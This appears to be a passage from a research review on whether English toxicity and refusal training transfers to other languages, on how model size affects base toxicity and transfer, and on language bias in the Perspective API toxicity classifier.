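In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) propose that a very small set of neurons shared with English supports refusal in other languages, which is similar to Li and colleagues' explanation for toxicity. But they looked for these neurons in the attention parts of the model, whereas the toxicity research examined the MLPs, so the studies did not identify the same neurons.

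The languages with poor results also partly overlap. Llama 3.1 8B refused 93% of harmful requests in English, but 67% in Hindi and 51% in Korean, two of the languages in which mGPT's toxicity fell least. It also refused only 57% in Japanese, a class 5 language, which again suggests that the amount of text in a language is only part of the explanation. The models and tasks differ, so the overlap is only suggestive.

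The main reason for caution in applying findings about refusal to toxicity is that refusal seems to work like a threshold. A harmful request in Khmer may score nearly as high as it would in English but still get a full answer because it falls just below the threshold. Toxic continuation has no obvious threshold. Each neuron adds a little to the probability of an insult, so if training has a slightly weaker effect in another language, slightly more toxicity should remain. If so, the effect of English toxicity training would weaken gradually from one language to the next, and the sharp drop in refusals would overstate how much of that effect is lost.

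Weak links to English can make a model less safe, because a Swahili request may fail to activate what the model learned about refusal. But they could also reduce toxicity, since a model should be less likely to continue with abuse if a Swahili insult fails to activate the neurons that promote toxic words. English training would then have less toxicity to remove, and any that remained would come from neurons that respond mainly to Swahili, which training on English text might barely change. Li and colleagues' method could not have found such neurons, because they selected all their candidates with an English probe and English prompts.

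Researchers could still start with the English probe, checking whether it separates toxic from non-toxic Swahili or Yoruba text that native speakers have labelled, and whether English DPO changes its scores. This would show whether the toxicity signal weakens in the same way as the signal for harmful requests, without needing a toxicity classifier for those languages.

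## Whether larger base models are more toxic

The relative reduction in toxicity from preference tuning depends on how toxic the base model was. If larger base models are more toxic, the same toxicity after tuning counts as a larger reduction. A fair comparison of tuning across model sizes therefore has to account for how size affects toxicity before tuning.

### The Pythia test

The most controlled evidence comes from Pythia, a family of base models that differ mainly in size. Its developers trained them all on the same mostly English text, with otherwise matching settings. Jain and colleagues had eight of these models continue the 5,000 English prompts in the smaller version of PTP.

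| Parameters | AT | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.210 | 37.5% |
| 160 million | 0.249 | 43.0% |
| 410 million | 0.295 | 46.7% |
| 1 billion | 0.312 | 48.7% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.318 | 48.5% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.323 | 48.6% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.328 | 49.7% |
| 12 billion | 0.328 | 49.3% |

AT rose by 0.118 from the smallest model to the largest, and 0.102 of that rise occurred below 1 billion parameters. Jain and colleagues report a Cohen's d of at least 0.3 between the smallest model and those with 1 billion parameters or more, but no more than 0.1 between the models with 2.8 and 12 billion. The published averages and standard deviations imply a d of about 0.44 between the models with 70 million and 1 billion parameters, which is close to the 0.40 between base and instruction-tuned models in the same study. In this family, very small models are clearly less toxic, but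 size makes little difference above about 1 billion parameters.

Toxicity probability rose by 31% and AT by 56%. Toxicity probability had less room to rise because even the smallest model produced a toxic continuation for more than a third of the prompts.

Across all the base models they tested, Jain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.015 between the number of parameters and the toxicity of continuations. This is practically zero, though statistically significant because there are so many continuations. However, scores vary a great deal within each model, which keeps the correlation low even when size matters. In the Pythia family, AT rose by more than half, yet a rough calculation from the results gives a correlation of only about 0.09.

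Differences between model families also hide the effect of size. On the same English prompts, MPT 7B had an AT of 0.285, while Pythia 6.9B had 0.328. That gap is larger than the increase in AT from Pythia 410M to Pythia 12B.

### Why earlier studies disagreed

Researchers had disagreed for several years before the Pythia test about whether larger models are more toxic. *LLaMA* (2023), which introduced Meta's first Llama models, reports that toxicity increased with size. Each model continued about 100,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, always producing the most probable next token. AT was almost flat at 0.106, 0.104 and 0.107 for the models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters, then rose to 0.128 at 65 billion, which looks more like a jump in one model than a steady trend.

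*Llama 2* (2023) is weaker evidence that toxicity increases with model size than its role in this debate suggests. It reports increased toxicity in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter base models and suggests that more training data or a different data mix may be the cause. On ToxiGen, a test built around statements about minority groups, the toxicity score rose from 23.1 for the original 13-billion-parameter Llama model to 26.1 for the Llama 2 model of the same size, so size can't explain the increase. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 24.6, lower than the 13-billion one.

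Gehman and colleagues, however, found almost no difference in toxicity between GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and a version of GPT-2 more than a thousand times smaller. Both had an EMT of 0.75 on toxic prompts, and on non-toxic prompts GPT-3 had 0.52 and GPT-2 had 0.51. OpenAI had designed GPT-3's training data to resemble GPT-2's. GPT-1, which is about the same size as this GPT-2 but was trained on books, had a higher EMT on both toxic prompts (0.78) and non-toxic prompts (0.58).

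*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) compared two DeepMind models, Gopher (280 billion parameters) and Chinchilla (70 billion). Each generated 25,000 texts without a prompt. The mean toxicity score was 0.081 for Gopher and 0.087 for Chinchilla, and the 95th-percentile scores were also close, at 0.230 and 0.238. The paper concludes that models that fit their training text better are not necessarily more toxic.

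To reconcile these results, *LLaMA* suggests that toxicity may depend on size only within a model family, an idea Jain and colleagues later tested with Pythia. Gopher is larger than Chinchilla but performs worse, because DeepMind trained Chinchilla on more text. Comparing them therefore varies both size and training, whose effects on toxicity could cancel out. GPT-2 and GPT-3 also differ in more than size.

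This is probably part of the answer, but the use of prompts matters too. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper that introduced Gopher, tested Gopher-family models with 44 million to 280 billion parameters. When the models continued toxic prompts, toxicity rose with model size and levelled off near 7.1 billion parameters. Without prompts, toxicity was low and did not rise with size. The comparison of Chinchilla and Gopher used only unprompted text, so it would probably have found little difference even if both models had belonged to one family.

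The choice of metric may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Gehman and colleagues reported EMT and toxicity probability, which both depend on the worst continuations. From the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to the 12-billion-parameter one, AT rose by 32% but toxicity probability rose by 15%. A study that reports only worst-case metrics is therefore less likely to detect an effect of model size.

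### Base models outside English

There is much less evidence for other languages. Three model families allow a comparison of two base models on the same prompts. The comparisons for Llama 2 and BLOOM come from the founding studies. *From One to Many* (Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) compares the 1.3 and 13 billion parameter versions of mGPT, which had the same pretraining data, in English, Russian, Portuguese, Arabic, Hindi and Korean.

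| Base models | Languages | Metric | Smaller model | Larger model | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and 13B | English, French, German, Spanish | AT | 0.271 | 0.298 | 10% |
| Llama 2 7B and 13B | Italian | AT | 0.256 | 0.286 | 12% |
| BLOOM 1.7B and 7.1B | 17 languages | AT | 0.122 | 0.139 | 14% |
| BLOOM 1.7B and 7.1B | 17 languages | Toxicity probability | 45.6% | 49.2% | 8% |
| BLOOM 1.7B and 7.1B | 17 languages | EMT | 0.493 | 0.517 | 5% |
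| mGPT 1.3B and 13B | Six languages | EMT | 0.44 | 0.46 | 5% |

The larger model was slightly more toxic in every comparison. For Llama 2, Cohen's d calculated from the published figures is about 0.13 in the high-resource group and 0.16 in Italian. In the mGPT comparison, the closest multilingual equivalent of the Pythia test, a tenfold increase in parameters raised EMT by only about 0.02.

English alone is unlikely to account for BLOOM's rise. Li and colleagues report an average over 17 languages, so if only English had changed, its toxicity probability would have had to rise by about 61 percentage points to lift the average by 3.6. The averages don't show which other languages contributed.

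The AT of Llama 2 and BLOOM also rose with model size in a range where Pythia's had nearly stopped rising. Pythia's AT increased by only 3% between 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, compared with 14% for BLOOM over a similar range. BLOOM's AT may have risen more because a multilingual model shares its parameters among many languages, so it behaves in each of them like a smaller English model. This wouldn't explain the result for Llama 2, which is mostly an English model. Its AT rose by 10% between 7 and 13 billion parameters, where Pythia's didn't change. The size at which toxicity levels off therefore seems to depend on the model family as well as on the languages.

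Differences between model families were again larger than the effect of size. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, toxicity probability before tuning was 15 percentage points higher for Llama 3 8B than for BLOOM 7.1B, a model of almost the same size. That is about four times the gap between the two BLOOM models.

A difference in base toxicity as small as BLOOM's has little effect on the relative reduction. If tuning brought both BLOOM models down to a toxicity probability of 10%, the relative reduction would be 78% for the smaller model and 80% for the larger one. Any much bigger difference in relative reduction between sizes would have to come from the tuning.

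### Memory for rare text

Jain and colleagues suggest that toxic text is uncommon in the training data, and that only models with more than about 1 billion parameters can learn to reproduce it. They compare this to earlier findings that larger models memorise more of their training text.

Memorization could directly affect the Pythia results. Jain and colleagues took some of PTP's English prompts from The Pile, which Pythia's developers also used for training. A large Pythia model may sometimes reproduce the rest of the toxic document that a prompt came from. Comparing the continuations with the real second halves of the documents would test this.

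However, unprompted toxicity did not rise with model size in the Gopher results. If small models had failed to learn rare toxic text, they should also have produced less of it without a prompt, so limited memory alone does not explain the results.

### Better matching of the prompt's tone

*Scaling Language Models* offers an explanation that fits those results better: larger models are better at matching a prompt's tone, so their continuations of toxic prompts are more toxic. It also found that larger models were better at recognising toxic comments. After seeing 20 labelled examples, the largest model reached an AUC of 0.76, while the smallest models did about as well as guessing or worse.

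This also fits the prompts used in the other studies. PTP's prompts are long and about half come from toxic documents, so they give a model plenty of toxic text to match. Pozzobon and colleagues instead used 600 template sentences from HolisticBias, a dataset about demographic groups, which they machine-translated. Those prompts are much less toxic, which may be why mGPT's toxicity hardly rose.

GPT-2 and GPT-3 had the same EMT even on toxic prompts, which is harder to explain. The prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts* average only 12 tokens, so perhaps a small model can match their tone as well as a large one.

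If larger models match tone better, they should also respond better to a polite prompt, but the evidence is mixed. When the Gopher researchers began prompts with a description of a respectful, polite and inclusive assistant, toxicity tended to fall slightly as models grew, except on the most toxic prompts. When the *LLaMA* researchers put a one-sentence request for a polite continuation before each prompt, AT rose from 0.081 at 7 billion parameters to 0.141 at 65 billion, and the largest model was more toxic with the request than without it. A long description of a conversation may set a tone more effectively than a single instruction, because base models have not learned to follow instructions.

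Little is known about tone matching in languages other than English. Across the models Jain and colleagues tested, the toxicity of prompts and continuations correlated most strongly in English, Czech and Hindi (about 0.60) and least in Russian, Chinese and Swedish (0.36 to 0.38). They suggest that models follow tone closely in English because they are good at the language, and in Czech and Hindi because tuning has changed their behaviour less in those languages. These correlations combine base and tuned models, so it is hard to test that explanation with them.

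### Filtering and poor output

Differences in how training data was filtered probably explain much of the difference in toxicity between model families, but they can't explain the rise within Pythia or mGPT, since all sizes in each family were trained on the same text. *OPT* (2022) found that its 175-billion-parameter model was more toxic than GPT-3, which is the same size, and suggests that unmoderated social media posts in the training data were the cause. Meta chose not to remove toxic text from Llama 2's training data, and *Llama 2* suggests this may be why the model did no better than others on toxicity.

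A more capable model also does not need to have learned from more toxic text. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) trained base models on data containing 0% to 25% text from 4chan, a message board known for abusive posts. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, was 31.2% with no 4chan text and 32.8% with 20%. Both scores are close to guessing, so they might not reveal a loss of ability that would appear in a stronger model.

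The remaining explanation is that some small models seem less toxic only because they write badly. *Cedille* (2022), which introduced a French language model, compared models on 50 prompts that a native speaker had translated into French. EMT was 0.63 for GPT-2 and 0.68 for GPT-3, but the researchers read GPT-2's output, found that it could not write sensible French, and concluded that its score was not comparable with the others. GPT-J, with about 6 billion parameters, had an EMT of 0.73, higher than that of the far larger GPT-3, so size did not determine the order among the models that could write French.

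Poor writing may also explain some of the low toxicity of the smallest Pythia models. It is less likely to explain BLOOM's, because the perplexity of BLOOM's continuations was nearly the same at both sizes. In languages with little training text, however, even a model with several billion parameters may write poorly, so toxicity in those languages could keep rising with model size well beyond the point where it levels off in English.

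A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that measured toxic continuations in newer multilingual base models at two or more sizes. Beniwal and colleagues, for example, tested newer models but only one size of each. The multilingual comparisons therefore cover models only up to 13 billion parameters.

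## Whether the reduction transfers better in larger models

Larger base models are usually only slightly more toxic than smaller ones, but size could still affect how much English tuning reduces toxicity in other languages. If larger models share more between languages, training them against English insults should prevent more Hindi or Korean ones, and the transfer ratio should rise with size.

There is fairly good evidence that larger models transfer other kinds of learning between languages better than smaller ones. The evidence on toxicity is much more limited, and most direct comparisons use a single language and two sizes of one base model.

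### Sharing between languages in larger models

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. To measure how much one language helps another, they trained one model on a single language and a second model on an even mix of two. They then counted how much text the second model needed to predict the first language equally well:

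$$
\text{transfer score} = \frac{2d_{\mathrm{mono}} - d_{\mathrm{bi}}}{d_{\mathrm{mono}}}
$$

Here $d_{\mathrm{mono}}$ is the amount of text the single-language model was trained on, and $d_{\mathrm{bi}}$ is the amount the two-language model needed to match it. Only half of the two-language model's text is in the language of interest, so if the other language makes no difference, the model needs twice as much text and the score is zero. Suppose the single-language model was trained on 42 billion tokens. The score is 0.5 if the two-language model matches it after 63 billion tokens, and −0.5 if that takes 105 billion.

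Most pairs of languages interfered with each other. In models with 2 billion parameters, the average score was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for other pairs. But scores improved as models grew. Pairs that helped each other, such as Spanish and Portuguese, improved modestly, while pairs that interfered, such as English and Chinese, improved more, moving closer to zero.

Longpre and colleagues also trained models on 4 to 50 languages at once and fitted a formula for the loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

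$$
L = L_\infty + A\,\frac{K^{0.11}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{-0.04}}{D^{\beta}}
$$

$K$ is the number of languages, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the amount of text per language. The researchers estimated the other symbols, which are constants, from the experiments. Adding languages raises the middle term because the languages share the same parameters, and a larger $N$ shrinks that term. The last term falls slightly as languages are added, because each one needs a little less text. By this formula, to cover four times as many languages without doing worse in any of them, a model needs 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total, or 32% less per language.

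Less interference could mean that a larger model represents languages more similarly, which the transfer of toxicity training seems to depend on. But it could also mean that a larger model has enough room to keep languages apart, in which case English training might reduce toxicity less in other languages. We can't tell from the loss alone which explanation is right.

In *LiveCLKTBench*, Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to English tuning. They trained finished models further in one language and tested them in others. The training documents described films, songs and sports matches from after the models' original training, so the models could not have learned the facts earlier. They asked the models multiple-choice questions in English, French, Spanish, Japanese and Mandarin. Their transfer score is the share of questions answered correctly in the documents' language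 that the model also answered correctly in the second language.

Larger models transferred more facts in every family tested, though the gains shrank as models grew. Model family and language also mattered. Among models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the average score ranged from 0.57 for OLMo 2 7B to 0.75 for Qwen2.5 7B, and transfer was weaker for Japanese and Mandarin than for the European languages. Learning a football score is quite different from learning to avoid insults, so this result makes it plausible, but does not show, that toxicity training transfers better in larger models.

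### Toxicity features in two sizes of Qwen3

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, looked for toxicity inside two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, using sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that express a model's internal vector as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. A feature often corresponds to something recognisable, such as text in Chinese.

The team took about 5,000 texts in each of 13 languages, half of them toxic. For each feature, they calculated how often it was active in toxic texts and subtracted how often it was active in clean ones. They kept up to ten features with the largest differences and classified a new text as toxic if any of these was active anywhere in it. They measured performance with F1, which is high when a classifier catches most toxic texts and flags few clean ones. In English, the best F1 was above 0.90 for both models,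 compared with the 0.67 that calling every text toxic would give.

They then applied the English features to the other languages. The features worked well in several European languages, including Russian and French, but less well in Arabic and Chinese and worst in Amharic. They performed better and more consistently across languages in the larger 8B model. When the team selected features separately in each language, the lists also overlapped somewhat more in that model.

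This is the most relevant evidence that size increases sharing, because the features concern toxicity and the languages include one with little text. It fits the explanation that English training works through parts of the model that respond to toxic text in many languages. But the experiment measured how well researchers could recognise toxic text from the model's internal activity, not how much toxic text the model wrote or how tuning changed that amount. The dictionary for the 8B model also contained twice as many features, which could explain some of the improvement.

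### Transfer ratios in Llama 2

Jain and colleagues' PTP results cover Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and three tuned versions of each (Llama 2-Chat, Tulu 2 and Tulu 2-DPO), so the reduction in toxicity can be calculated directly at both sizes. The table compares relative reductions in Italian with those in English, French, German and Spanish.

| Tuned model | AT reduction, four languages | AT reduction, Italian | Transfer ratio, AT | Transfer ratio, EMT | Transfer ratio, toxicity probability |
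|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 66% | 61% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 74% | 70% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 68% | 54% | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 55% | 51% | 0.93 | 0.89 | 1.01 |
| Tulu 2-DPO 7B | 65% | 52% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Tulu 2-DPO 13B | 64% | 58% | 0.91 | 0.93 | 1.02 |

On AT, the transfer ratio was higher at 13 billion parameters in all three cases. For Llama 2-Chat, it rose by only 0.02 on AT and fell slightly on EMT, from 0.924 to 0.917. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations gives a standard error of about 0.01 for the change on AT, so that rise could easily be noise.

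The increase for Tulu 2-DPO is about 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.02, and it appears on all three metrics. Sampling error therefore probably doesn't explain it, although a second training run at each size might give a different result. The reduction in Italian grew from 52% to 58% while the reduction in the other languages barely changed, as one would expect if transfer had improved.

A higher ratio doesn't always mean that tuning worked better in the larger model. Tulu 2's ratio rose from 0.80 at 7 billion parameters to 0.93 at 13 billion because the reduction in toxicity, which was smaller at 13 billion in both groups, shrank more in the four high-resource languages than in Italian. The 7B model was slightly less toxic in Italian, with an AT of 0.117 compared with 0.140 for the 13B model.

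The six comparisons are also not fully independent, because they all start from the same two base models and Tulu 2-DPO is Tulu 2 with further training. The larger base model has less than twice as many parameters as the smaller one. Italian is an easy test, so even a reliable improvement there would be little evidence of an improvement in Hindi, let alone Yoruba.

### Tuned models with 70 billion parameters

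Jain and colleagues also tested Llama 2-Chat and Tulu 2-DPO at 70 billion parameters, but they did not test the 70B base model, so the relative reduction cannot be calculated at that size. They found no conclusive relationship between size and toxicity in tuned models. From 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters, AT over the five languages fell and then rose for Llama 2-Chat, but rose and then fell for Tulu 2-DPO. The differences involving the 70B models were small, with Cohen's d below 0.15 in every case.

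The 70B results can show how much more toxic the tuned models were in Italian than in the other four languages. For Tulu 2-DPO, the gap in AT shrank from 0.026 at 7 billion parameters to 0.012 at 13 billion and 0.010 at 70 billion. For Llama 2-Chat, it stayed about the same, at 0.008, 0.009 and roughly 0.010. The last figure is approximate because it is calculated from an Italian AT of 0.096 and an average of 0.088 over all five languages.

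If the 70B base model were as toxic as the 13B one, the transfer ratio would be about 0.93 for Llama 2-Chat and 0.92 for Tulu 2-DPO, both close to their ratios at 13B. That assumption may be wrong, but these numbers give no evidence of a large improvement in transfer between 13B and 70B.

Jain and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lack of a clear trend. Developers may have chosen their training settings less carefully for the smaller models, and may also have used reward models suited to the answers of larger models. Harmful behaviour may also be harder to remove from a small model. These explanations are guesses, and they would affect English as well as other languages, so they don't directly predict how the transfer ratio should change.

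Tuning in the target language gave a similarly weak result. In the Japanese Swallow Instruct models, AT fell steadily from 0.159 at 7 billion parameters to 0.153 at 13 billion and 0.145 at 70 billion. The total difference is small, with a Cohen's d of about 0.1.

### BLOOMZ in Indonesian

Jain and colleagues tested only one family, BLOOMZ, at several sizes in all 17 languages. BLOOMZ is instruction-tuned rather than preference-tuned. The table compares its toxicity in the high-resource group with that in Indonesian.

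| Parameters | AT, high-resource | AT, Indonesian | Gap in AT | Gap in toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560 million | 0.142 | 0.163 | 0.021 | 3.9 points |
| 1.1 billion | 0.176 | 0.198 | 0.022 | 3.2 points |
| 1.7 billion | 0.179 | 0.230 | 0.051 | 8.4 points |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.219 | 0.046 | 8.5 points |
| 7.1 billion | 0.182 | 0.222 | 0.040 | 7.4 points |

The gap more than doubled between 1.1 and 1.7 billion parameters, then narrowed slightly. Comparing only the smallest and largest models therefore suggests that the gap grows with size, while starting at 1.7 billion suggests that it shrinks. The comparison starting at 1.7 billion is somewhat more informative, because the smallest model's short, poor continuations probably make its gap look smaller than it is.

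Without results for the BLOOM base models, neither comparison can show how well tuning transferred. The pattern may also be specific to Indonesian. Across the nine medium-resource languages, AT was 0.015 higher than in the high-resource group at 560 million parameters but about 0.01 lower at every larger size.

### Why the larger models improved less in the English DPO experiment

Li and colleagues reduced toxicity probability by 86% in BLOOM 1.7B but by only 71% in BLOOM 7.1B. Taken at face value, this suggests that English training works less well as models grow.

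The training method is a serious confound, because Li and colleagues used adapters only for the larger models. Their method, QLoRA, saves memory by leaving the original parameters fixed. For each table of parameters $W$, QLoRA adds a correction:

$$
W' = W + \frac{a}{r}\,BA
$$

Training changes only $A$ and $B$, two much smaller tables whose product has the same shape as $W$. The rank $r$ limits how complex the correction can be, and $a$ scales its strength. Li and colleagues set $r$ to 64 and $a$ to 16. They think the small number of trainable parameters is very likely why toxicity fell less in the larger models.

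To examine this explanation, they also trained BLOOM 1.7B with QLoRA, which changes the method while holding size constant. Toxicity should fall by about as much as it did in BLOOM 7.1B if the adapters are responsible, or by about as much as it did when they updated all of the smaller model's parameters if size is responsible. Updating every parameter of BLOOM 7.1B would test more directly what the larger model can do, but it requires far more memory.

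Other training settings differed too. Li and colleagues trained the adapters in batches of four examples for up to 20 passes through the data, ending early if results on held-out data stopped improving. Since larger training steps reduced toxicity further in mGPT, different settings could have changed the comparison between sizes.

Even without these confounds, a smaller reduction would not show worse transfer, because English could also have improved less in the larger model. The published averages combine English with the other 16 languages, so they only show that the transfer ratio is at least 0.84 for BLOOM 1.7B and at least 0.67 for BLOOM 7.1B. If toxicity probability in English also fell by 71% in BLOOM 7.1B, its transfer ratio would be about 1. A fair test would require training both sizes with the same method and reporting English separately.

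### Refusal training at 8 and 70 billion parameters

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* compares more closely matched models of different sizes, although it studies harmful requests rather than toxic continuations. The researchers started with 8B and 70B Llama models that answered most harmful requests because other developers had removed the refusal direction. They then used DPO to teach the models to refuse again, and compared training in different languages.

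Language models wrote harmful questions in 12 European languages for the training data. An ordinary Llama 3.1 70B wrote the preferred answers, which were refusals, and a version with its refusal direction removed wrote the rejected ones. The researchers kept only pairs that passed checks by two safety classifiers, which left 2,889 training pairs per language. A separate test set of 1,400 questions per language covered 14 kinds of harm, from violent crime to election fraud.

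The paper lists the same DPO settings for both model sizes, including three passes through the data. The starting models may still differ in more than size, because the 8B model was a community version called NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated.

The table shows the average percentage of test questions that received a harmful answer. The higher-resource languages are English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. The lower-resource ones are Czech, Latvian, Lithuanian, Polish, Slovak and Slovenian, although Czech and Polish are in class 4.

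| Training languages | 8B, higher-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, higher-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six higher-resource languages | 2.6 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All 12 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| All except English | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |

English training carried over strongly to other languages at both sizes, but less completely in the larger model. Harmful answers in English fell by 99% at 8B and by more than 99% at 70B, while those in the six lower-resource languages fell by 94% and 87%. The equivalent of the transfer ratio is therefore 0.96 for the smaller model and 0.87 for the larger one. The 70B model did worst in Slovenian, where it still gave harmful answers to 20% of the questions.

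Training on all 12 languages reversed the ranking. Harmful answers in the lower-resource languages fell to 0.8% at 70B, compared with 6.0% at 8B. This mix contained 12 times as many examples as the English-only one, so comparing the two mixes does not separate the effect of more languages from that of more data. But both sizes were trained on the same mix, so the extra data alone does not explain the larger model's lower rate.

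### Safe answers in the wrong language

Part of the 8B model's apparent advantage after English training comes from answering in English, since an English refusal to a Slovak question still counts as safe. In the lower-resource languages, the 8B model answered in the language of the question only 47% of the time, compared with almost 100% for the 70B model. In Slovak, the 8B model did so 23% of the time.

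If all of the 8B model's harmful answers were in the language of the question, they would make up an average of about 7.7% of its answers in those languages, compared with 9.1% for the 70B model. This rough correction narrows the gap a lot, though 7.7% is an upper limit because some of the harmful answers may have been in English. The difference disappears in Slovak but remains in Slovenian, where the corrected figure for the 8B model is at most 4.8%, against 20% for the 70B model.

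The researchers also trained the 8B model on one language at a time. After training on French, it gave harmful answers to only 1.9% of Slovak questions, but just 8% of its answers were in Slovak. After training on Italian, it gave harmful answers to 25% of the questions, and 79% of its answers were in Slovak. The safety figures alone would misleadingly make French seem a far better training language for Slovak users.

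Averaged over all 12 test languages, training in English left 2.5% of answers harmful, the lowest share for any single training language, while training in Latvian left the highest, 21%. The paper reports similar results for related languages, such as Czech and Polish, which fits the general finding that transfer depends on how close two languages are. The researchers did not repeat these runs at 70B, so it is unclear whether a larger model would depend less on the choice of training language.

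English training also did less damage to the larger model's writing. The researchers gave each model 50 simple tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence or making a polite request, and had another model rate the answers from 1 to 5. In the lower-resource languages, the average rating for doing the task correctly fell from 2.1 to 1.1 at 8B and from 4.2 to 3.5 at 70B. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, neither model's average score changed by more than 0.1 percentage points.

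This is relevant to Neplenbroek and colleagues' objection to relying on transfer. English-only training may suit a larger model better, even if the transfer ratio is no higher, because its users are more likely to get a usable answer in their own language.

### The same models on toxic prompts

The researchers also tested the 8B models on RTP-LX and PTP prompts. They again used safety classifiers to count harmful answers, rather than scoring toxicity with Perspective API. RTP-LX covered all 12 languages, and PTP covered eight of them, of which only Czech and Polish were lower-resource.

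| Training languages | RTP-LX, higher-resource | RTP-LX, lower-resource | PTP, higher-resource | PTP, Czech and Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.6 | 15.7 | 19.4 | 19.3 |
| English only | 1.6 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Six higher-resource languages | 2.6 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| All 12 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| All except English | 1.7 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 2.2 |

Every mix greatly reduced harmful answers. This somewhat supports the idea that training a model to refuse harmful requests also affects how it responds to toxic text, although the training pairs contained questions about crimes rather than insults for the model to continue.

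After English training, the rates were lower in the lower-resource languages than in the higher-resource ones. Language switching is again a likely reason, so the lower rates may not mean that the reduction transferred better to those languages. On PTP, the rate was between 3.7% and 4.6% in French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and between 2.1% and 2.5% in Czech, German and Polish, the languages in which the same model had most often switched to English on the main test. The paper doesn't report the 70B models' results on these prompts, so its evidence on toxic text covers only one model size.

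### What larger models gain from their developers' tuning

The researchers also tested models as their developers had released them. In the lower-resource languages, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 18.5% of the test questions and Llama 3.1 70B to 4.4%. In the higher-resource languages, the figures were 2.0% and 1.6%. Both models answered almost entirely in the language of the question, so switching languages doesn't explain the difference. A second table gives somewhat different numbers for some languages, but the larger model still gives far fewer harmful answers in the lower-resource languages.

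Qwen2.5 shows the same pattern over a smaller range of sizes. From the 7B to the 14B model, averages calculated from the results for individual languages fall from 5.7% to 2.8% in the higher-resource group and from 16.6% to 3.7% in the lower-resource group. Users of Slovenian, Lithuanian or Latvian therefore benefited considerably from the larger versions of both families.

These results seem to contradict the experiment with English-only DPO, in which the larger model did worse in the lower-resource languages. One possible explanation is that the developers' safety training included other languages. The 70B model improved greatly when the researchers trained it on all 12 languages, and the released models may also have benefited from multilingual examples. Another possible explanation is that a larger model understands these languages better, so it applies what it learned more reliably.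 The figures aren't enough to separate these explanations without the base models and details of the training data.

After English training, the 70B model gave harmful answers to 20% of the questions in Slovenian, compared with 1.5% after training on all 12 languages. At least for refusal, a large model did not make up for missing training data in the language. The Llama 2 results in Italian are too narrow to show whether the same is true of training against toxic continuations.

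## How far toxicity scores can be trusted outside English

Most toxicity scores for model continuations come from an automatic classifier, usually Perspective API. If a model scores higher in Hindi than in English, it may be more toxic in Hindi, or the classifier may make different mistakes in the two languages. The same two explanations are possible when tuning seems to reduce toxicity less in one language than in another.

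### Which languages Perspective covers and when it closes

Perspective API's homepage lists 18 languages: the 17 in PTP, plus Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). The list does not include Swahili, Yoruba or Amharic, so the service can't be used to score toxicity in the languages with the least evidence.

As of early December 2026, Perspective is still running, but Jigsaw will close it after 31 December and offers no help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas in February. Once the service closes, nobody will be able to score new continuations on the scale used in the two founding studies or check those studies' published scores.

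Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues used Perspective to score 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including PTP, and released an archive of the scores. Researchers can run a new classifier on the same texts to see how its scores differ from Perspective's in each language. But the archive can't provide Perspective scores for a new model's continuations.

Perspective also doesn't use the same model for every language. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) describes one multilingual model that works without a fixed vocabulary, but Jain and colleagues report that the service uses separate single-language models for German and Portuguese. These two languages appear repeatedly in the evidence of bias.

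### Languages that score too high or too low

Perspective rated more of the Aya team's machine-translated prompts as toxic in German, Hindi, Korean and Portuguese than in other languages, although all the prompts were non-toxic in English. The team removed the prompts rated toxic and had three models continue the rest in 14 languages. All three models' continuations were rated toxic much more often in German and Portuguese than in the other languages. The models are closely related and could share a real weakness in those two languages, but *Aya Model* warns that the classifier's bias may be responsible.

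In *From One to Many*, Pozzobon and colleagues removed that ambiguity by scoring the same sentences in several languages instead of scoring model continuations. They machine-translated 50 clearly toxic English sentences into five languages. Average scores were higher in German and Portuguese, and 34 of the 50 sentences scored higher in Portuguese than in English. The researchers checked the Portuguese translations by hand, so mistranslation is unlikely to explain the higher Portuguese scores.

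The most thorough evidence concerns German. *Toxic Bias* (2023) examined tweets from German-speaking and other EU countries, as well as Wikipedia summaries in German and English, and found that Perspective gives German text significantly higher scores. The researchers could not trace the bias to particular German words, according to *Uncovering a German Toxic Language Bias in Google’s AI Tool*, an article from the California research institute ISI. Unusual characters didn't explain it either, since texts in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese showed no similar rise. *Toxic Bias* attributes the problem to Perspective's multilingual model. If Jain and colleagues are right that German and Portuguese have separate models, those models are a likelier source and would also explain why Portuguese has a similar bias.

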